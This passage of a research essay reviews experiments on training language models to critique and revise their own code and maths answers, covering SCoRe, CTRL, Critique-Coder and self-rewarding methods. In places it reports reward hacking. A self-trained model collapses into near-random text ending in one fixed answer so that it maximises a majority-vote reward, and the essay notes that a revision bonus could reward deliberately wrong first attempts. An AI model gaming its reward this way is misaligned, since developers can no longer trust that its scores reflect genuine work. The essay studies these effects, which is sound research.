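In the first revision, giving the model the checklist alone helped about as much as adding verdicts on which items had failed. The verdicts became important in later revisions, probably because they changed after every round while the checklist stayed the same. A model with only the checklist had to identify what was still missing, and it mostly stopped improving after one pass.

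These models are from 2025. The first prompt didn't include the checklist, so a good first prompt might have achieved much of the same gain. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may have contained part of the solution. A list of general rules about code would help less.

In another of their tests, models that received feedback on only half of the items fixed those and still struggled with the rest. Problems that such a list omits may therefore go unfixed, so a reviewer with only a rule about long functions may split up the invoice program but leave three copies of the tax calculation in it.

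Some evidence also suggests that adding criteria to a general request for improvement helps. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote training instructions under the same guidance, with or without feedback based on a rubric. The rubric gave better results on every measure but one. In *CriticGen* (2026), a trained critic always had the same rubric, but leaving either the reasons or the suggested changes out of its training cut the rate of successful refinement from 73.5% to about 61%. So a critic may need to learn to diagnose faults and propose changes, even when it has the right criteria.

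### What evidence and extra attempts contribute

A reviewer with a browser or an analyser has evidence as well as criteria. Sansford and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of their critics by having Distill-Qwen-14B revise its pages without any critique. Its score rose by 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one round with the critics. But the round with critics used about twice as many tokens, and the visual critic was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than Distill-Qwen-14B. When Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, one round still raised its score by 4.9%. A more capable reviewer can't explain that gain, so it must come from the screenshot, the critics' instructions or the second attempt.

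*Harness-of-Harness* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, which built 45 games in a loop of three rounds and scored 71.5 out of 100 on average. The average fell to 65.2 without feedback from the evidence gathered in earlier rounds, and to 63.4 when instead the plan could not change between rounds. Deciding what to do next therefore mattered about as much as the evidence.

Adding agents doesn't help by itself. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a pipeline of several agents running on local models used almost 30 times as many tokens as a direct answer and was the least accurate method on both tasks tested.

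*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a placebo to test whether the content of tool feedback matters. The test covered 290 cases in which a small code model had failed its first eight attempts at a programming task. The model then had four more attempts with different kinds of help. The totals in the second and third rows were calculated from the published differences.

| What the model saw | Cases solved |
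|---|---|
| The task only, for a fresh attempt | 26 |
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from running it | 26 |

The facts clearly helped more than generic bullet points in the same format. But seeing its own failed code had made the model worse, and the facts only brought it back to the level of a fresh attempt. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than current coding agents, so the tie with fresh attempts may not hold for those agents. The result still shows that comparing tool feedback only with plain revision isn't enough, because the feedback can beat plain revision by a wide margin and be no better than starting again.

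*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-review with repeated sampling using the same number of tokens. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, sampling with a majority vote did better in all 18 comparisons. At 7 billion weights, choosing among finished answers was no longer clearly harmful, but rewriting them still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. The reviewers had no criteria or tools, so this shows how little the extra calls achieve when the review adds no new information. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), by contrast, reports that when a critic was trained alongside the agent, the advantage of guided revision over the same number of fresh attempts grew late in training.

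The refactoring experiment didn't compare a guided run with several basic runs using a similar number of tokens. In Java, a guided run used 5.4 times as many tokens as a basic one, enough for five basic runs. If those runs were independent, at least one would produce a working improvement 87% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a single guided run. The true figure would be lower because some files are hard on every attempt, and picking out the working version would require the hidden tests. Without this comparison, it isn't clear whether the tool is more useful for guiding the revision or for choosing among drafts.

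### Whose judgement the gain depends on

A list of criteria from a person is new information about what that person wants, so an improvement that depends on it isn't intrinsic self-correction, even if the same model writes, reviews and revises.

The improvement can still depend on ability the model already had. How much the improvement shows about that ability depends on what the help contains. Rajasekaran's four criteria were the same for every web page, so they couldn't contain the solution for any particular one. The generator had to work out what originality meant for a Dutch art museum. A CodeHealth report is specific to one program, but the model could have extracted much of its information from the code itself, for example by counting the lines in a function. A test result shows what happened when the program ran, which the model may not be able to predict. A checklist based on a reference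 answer can contain part of the answer.

The first two kinds of help are therefore better evidence of unused ability than the last two. If a model splits up an overlong function as soon as a tool flags it, the model already had the ability to split functions. Training on test results may not have rewarded it for doing so unprompted. But the model may also have lacked information about what the user wanted, because "improve maintainability" is a vague request. The basic agent renamed variables, which was one reasonable response.

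A model could write its own criteria instead of relying on human ones, but *RubricBench* (2026) suggests that models are not yet good at this. In one example, the task was impossible as stated. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric checked for details such as particular software libraries. The two rubrics led to opposite verdicts, and a misleading answer that looked complete passed under the model's rubric. Even the method that recovered the most human criteria found only 53.8% of them, and it started from high-level criteria written by people.

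For the invoice program, a model would probably list short functions, clear names and no duplicated code, but not the business's plan to add a second kind of discount.

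## Training models to critique and revise

A list of criteria or a measuring tool gives the reviewer more information without changing its weights. Developers can also train a model to review and revise by rewarding it for doing both well. The model may then find faults it used to miss and spoil fewer correct answers. But a reward for reviewing also covers only some qualities. If it depends only on tests, the reviewer could get much better at finding bugs without learning to flag the three-hundred-line function.

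### Why examples of correction were not enough

The obvious way to teach revision is to collect successful revisions and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of mathematics problems called MATH.

The researchers built two kinds of training data. For the first, the model answered many problems and revised its answers, and the researchers kept only the runs in which a wrong answer became right. For the second, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone.

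| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

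(The last two columns are shares of all problems.)

The model trained only on successful revisions changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before, presumably because none of its examples showed an answer that should stay the same. Adding such examples stopped most of the damage, but the model then rarely changed anything. In the last row, revision never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern "behaviour collapse", in which the model gives its best answer first and then makes trivial edits or none.

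The other problem was that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before training. As it trained on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it was making. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and later use a distribution shift.

### Rewarding the second attempt

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own latest answers, but it did not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second attempts, both attempts improved, but the difference between them did not grow. The model earned the same reward for repeating a strong first answer as for improving a weak one, and it learned to repeat its first answer.

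Their solution, called SCoRe, trains in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can therefore earn more only by revising better.
2. The model earns a reward for each correct attempt, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1.

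With α = 2, a model that corrects a wrong answer gets a total reward of 3. It gets 2 for two right attempts, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The model would therefore get the most reward by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong and then correcting it. It doesn't seem to have done so on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

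After both stages, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The recovery rate rose from about 10% in the original model to 14.5%, while the harm rate fell from 30% to about 2%, so the model had learned mainly to keep correct answers.

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved the effect of revision by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points in the original model to a gain of 4.4 in the trained one. A stricter comparison is with a model trained in a similar way to give a single answer. That model scored 61.8% on its first attempt, so learning to revise added 2.6 points but required a second attempt.

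The method also outperformed repeated sampling. A majority vote over 32 answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5. Untrained self-review has usually done worse than repeated sampling in such comparisons, as it did in Mirzaei's experiments.

For code, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the short Python tasks of MBPP and tested it on those of HumanEval. Revision raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 52.4% to 64.6% for the trained model, and from 53.7% to 56.7% for the original model. The skill carried over to new tasks, but the evaluation measured the same thing that training had rewarded, which was passing tests. The models are also old, and the training covered only one round of revision.

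### Rewarding critiques that lead to working code

In SCoRe, one model answers and revises, and it never has to explain what was wrong. Other researchers have trained a separate critic and judged its feedback by what another model does with it. *RL4F* (2023) trained a critic in this way to help GPT-3, whose own weights stayed fixed. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea for code, under the name CTRL. The generator, which writes and revises the programs, was Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion weights. The critic started as a copy of it. Training went like this:

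1. Draft: the generator writes a program, and a script runs the tests on it.
2. Hints: the model writes a critique of the program with the help of a hint based on the test results. If the program passed, the hint encourages brief praise. If it failed completely, the hint suggests starting again. If it failed in part, the hint contains the error message and the test case.
3. Imitation: the critic learns to write these critiques without seeing the hints.
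4. Reinforcement: the critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft once for each critique. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The update favours critiques that score above the average for that draft.

After training, the critic works without tests. Each critique ends with a verdict, and the loop stops when the verdict is that the program is correct. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems.

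| Feedback to the generator | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Fully trained critic | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Untrained critic, five rounds | 9.21% | 3.76% | 2.42% |
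| Fully trained critic, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The untrained critic, which is the generator reviewing its own work, achieved very little. The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained one did with them, so training can build into the model some of the help a reviewer would otherwise need from outside. Imitation alone didn't manage this, because it increased damage nearly as much as it increased repairs. Training also made further rounds worthwhile, with four more rounds adding 4.5 points for the trained critic and less than one point for the untrained critic.

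The gains were much smaller on other problems. On MBPP+, a set of basic tasks, one round with the trained critic raised the share solved from 77.8% to 78.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, five rounds raised it from 30.5% to 33.4%.

The trained critic could also help a stronger generator, though not reliably. Over five rounds, it raised the share of CodeContests problems GPT-4o solved from 20.6% to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o solved 34.1% of the problems with the trained critic and 35.5% with the untrained one.

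### What the test reward teaches a critic about structure

Xie and colleagues did not measure design quality, but they did report how often programs ran out of time. On LiveCodeBench, 10.5% of first drafts did. After a revision, the rate was 16.6% with feedback from the trained critic and 8.9% with feedback from GPT-4o. They attribute the increase with the trained critic to more comprehensive solutions. The reward did little to encourage fast programs, since a slow program that passed earned the same reward as a fast one.

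The trained critic also led to larger rewrites. The average similarity between draft and revision was 0.31 with the trained critic and 0.48 with self-critique. Xie and colleagues read this as a willingness to recommend major structural changes. But in competition problems a structural change often means a different algorithm, and a low similarity score shows only that much of the code changed.

The invoice program already passes its tests, so in the imitation stage the critic would learn to praise it briefly. In the reinforcement stage, suppose the critic writes eight critiques. Six approve the program, and the generator leaves it working. Two recommend splitting the long function, and one of those splits breaks a test. The successful split gets a reward of 1, the same as approval, and the failed one gets 0. Advice to split the function therefore averages 0.5, while approval averages 1. The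 update would make the advice rarer, even if the successful split greatly improved the program.

The numbers are invented, but a critic would still learn not to recommend restructuring whenever it carries some risk and earns no reward. The effect could reverse for drafts that fail their tests. If a bug is hard to fix because the code is tangled, a critique that recommends untangling it may lead to more passing revisions, and the critic would learn to give that advice. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

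### Rewarding correct verdicts

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, rewarded the verdict and ignored what anyone did with the critique. On a fifth of the training problems, the model read a finished solution, wrote a critique and ended with "True" or "False". It earned 1 if this agreed with a label based on tests. On the rest, it wrote programs and earned the share of tests they passed. (A solution counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so some labels were probably wrong.)

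Qwen3-4B's average score on several coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 45.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 47.2 after reinforcement learning that mixed in critique problems. Raising the share of critique problems further lowered the average, to 46.2 when they made up half the problems and to 44.5, slightly below the score before training, when they made up all of them.

The benefit extended beyond code to four kinds of logic problem, where the average score rose from 46.7 to 48.8 with ordinary training and to 52.8 with the mixture. This is good evidence that practice at judging code can improve reasoning about other subjects. But logic problems also have right and wrong answers, so the improvement was still in correctness.

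Training did not make the model better at reviewing its own finished work. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and judge each solution 64 times. Picking the solution with the most approvals brought no improvement, even though training had rewarded this kind of verdict. They argue that a model can't reliably judge a final answer without the reasoning behind it, and that the training helped by making the model think more carefully before it answered.

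The mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found could be another cause. The solutions in the critique training came from a different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, so the critic never practised on its own mistakes, which it is most likely to repeat when it reviews a solution. Repeating the training with the critic's own solutions would show whether this matters.

Ruan and colleagues also say that their training improves code quality, citing a large increase in explanatory comments. Comments might help someone reading the invoice program, but they wouldn't make the function any shorter, and model judges already tend to score commented code too highly.

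### Ranking runs with the same test result

A model's own preferences can also become part of its reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method in which an agent attempts each software task eight times. When all eight attempts fail, a reward based only on tests gives no training signal. So the model being trained also compares the failed attempts in pairs and picks the one that made more useful progress. When judging, the model sees the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It also sees the reference patch, which is never shown to the agent.

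A script turns the preferences into a score q between −1 and 1 for each run. The reward is then

R = test result + a × q

where the test result is 1 or 0. In the main experiments, a was 0.15 for failed runs and 0 for runs that passed, so a passing run always earned more than a failed one.

After 400 steps of training on tests plus bonuses based on rankings, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% after training on tests alone. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores after 270 steps were 35.5% and 34.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not help, so the content of the rankings mattered.

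The passing runs are the interesting ones for design. Wu and colleagues also ranked these, with instructions to prefer targeted edits that address the root cause and are unlikely to break anything else. Ranking only the passing runs raised the smaller model's score from 31.0% to 32.0%. Ranking only the failed runs raised it to 33.2%, and ranking both did no better than that.

Ranking passing runs may still be useful, because the scores depend on tests and would not reflect an improvement in code structure. Dong and colleagues also ranked passing runs, but they examined the code itself, and it received better ratings. Wu and colleagues examined how the agents worked and found that, with the failure ranking, agents searched less and tested slightly more often after editing.

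The judge in this method changes along with the agent. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of its choices with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by F1, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Choosing randomly between two runs would score about 0.5. The judge therefore agreed only moderately with Kimi K2.5, even though it had access to the reference patch.

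### What happens when self-training continues

A judge that changes with the model can drift away from the truth altogether. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model could get without an outside check. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and every answer that agreed with the majority earned a reward of 1. This is a kind of sharpening, because it makes the model's most common answers even more common.

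Self-training worked well at first. With two of the three training sets, the self-trained model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, the two models improved at a similar rate until the self-trained model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. The self-trained model then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly.

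The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward because, if all 32 answers are identical, they all agree with the majority.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stopping early: true answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find roughly where accuracy peaked.
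- Fixed answers: the original model voted on every problem before training began, and those answers never changed. Training was stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- Easier problems: training on the easiest third of the set held off the collapse through three passes over the data.

Early stopping would be the easiest method to apply to program design. Programmers could rate a sample of the model's programs at intervals, and training would end when the ratings fell. Fixed answers would be harder to use because the invoice program has no single right structure to store, whereas in mathematics a script can compare any new answer with a stored one. A frozen copy of the reviewer would have to score programs unlike any it had seen, and the model could learn to produce programs that the reviewer overrates, as happened with the Qwen Team's judges of web pages.

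### Training a loop's gains into the first draft

If a loop produces better work, a developer can train the model to write that work directly. Sansford and colleagues did this with their loop for web pages. They ran it on 1,200 requests and kept the version of each page that their model judge scored highest. Then they trained Distill-Qwen-14B to write those pages from the requests alone.

| Version | Overall score (of 10) | Code quality | Tokens |
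|---|---|---|---|
| Original first draft | 5.24 | 4.92 | 2,571 |
| After three rounds of review | 5.69 | 4.76 | 45,808 |
| Best version from the loop | 6.17 | 5.30 | 23,662 |
| First draft after training | 5.47 | 5.10 | 2,583 |

The new first draft had about a quarter of the gain of the loop's best version and about half the gain of its third round. The third round is the fairer comparison because the best version was chosen using the judge's scores, so the judge's errors inflate that version's average. Half the gain for about an eighteenth of the tokens is a good tradeoff, though some of that gain came from the stronger model that supplied the visual critiques.

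Training on the loop's results raised the code quality score by 3.6%, even though the rounds of review had lowered it. Code quality made up a quarter of the overall score from the judge that picked the training pages, and the best versions also scored higher on it than the first drafts did, so training improved a quality that the selection covered.

A review pass probably adds less once the first draft already includes its gains. If the loop still ended at 5.69 with the trained model, its benefit would shrink from 0.45 points to 0.22. Sansford and colleagues didn't run the loop on the trained model, though, and a better first draft could also lead to a better final one. In the SCoRe experiments, the ordinary reward for second attempts had a similar effect. The improvement came in the first attempts, and the model rarely changed its answer afterwards.

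### Whether judgement of correctness extends to design

The evidence that critique training transfers from one subject to another is fairly good. It includes the logic results from *Critique-Coder* and a test by Xie and colleagues, who trained a critic only on programming problems. They tested it on JudgeBench, where it had to choose the better of two GPT-4o answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its overall accuracy was 64.3%, competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

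None of these experiments tested whether training on one quality improves another. The closest evidence is the extra comments, larger rewrites and increase in timeouts, which don't point to better structure. A direct test would take few resources. Researchers could take pairs of programs that pass the same tests, one well structured and one with a single enormous function, and ask the critic to choose between them before and after it is trained on correctness. Better choices after training would show that learning to judge correctness also helps the critic judge design, while worse choices would show that the reward had taught it to approve any program that passes the tests.

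Developers could also reward the critic for structure directly. The ranking that Dong and colleagues used comes closest to a reward for maintainability, but it rewarded agents for writing good patches, not for reviewing them. CTRL would need only one more step, in which another agent tries to add the second kind of discount after the generator has revised the invoice program. The critic would earn its reward only if both the old tests and the new ones passed. The consecutive pull requests in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* could supply such tasks.

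With this reward, advising the coder to split the long function would score higher than approving the code whenever the split made the next change easier. The reward would take a lot of compute, because every critique would require a revision and then a whole further task. It would also be noisy, because the second agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the code's structure. And the critic would learn what makes code easy for an agent to change, which may differ from what makes it easy for a person.
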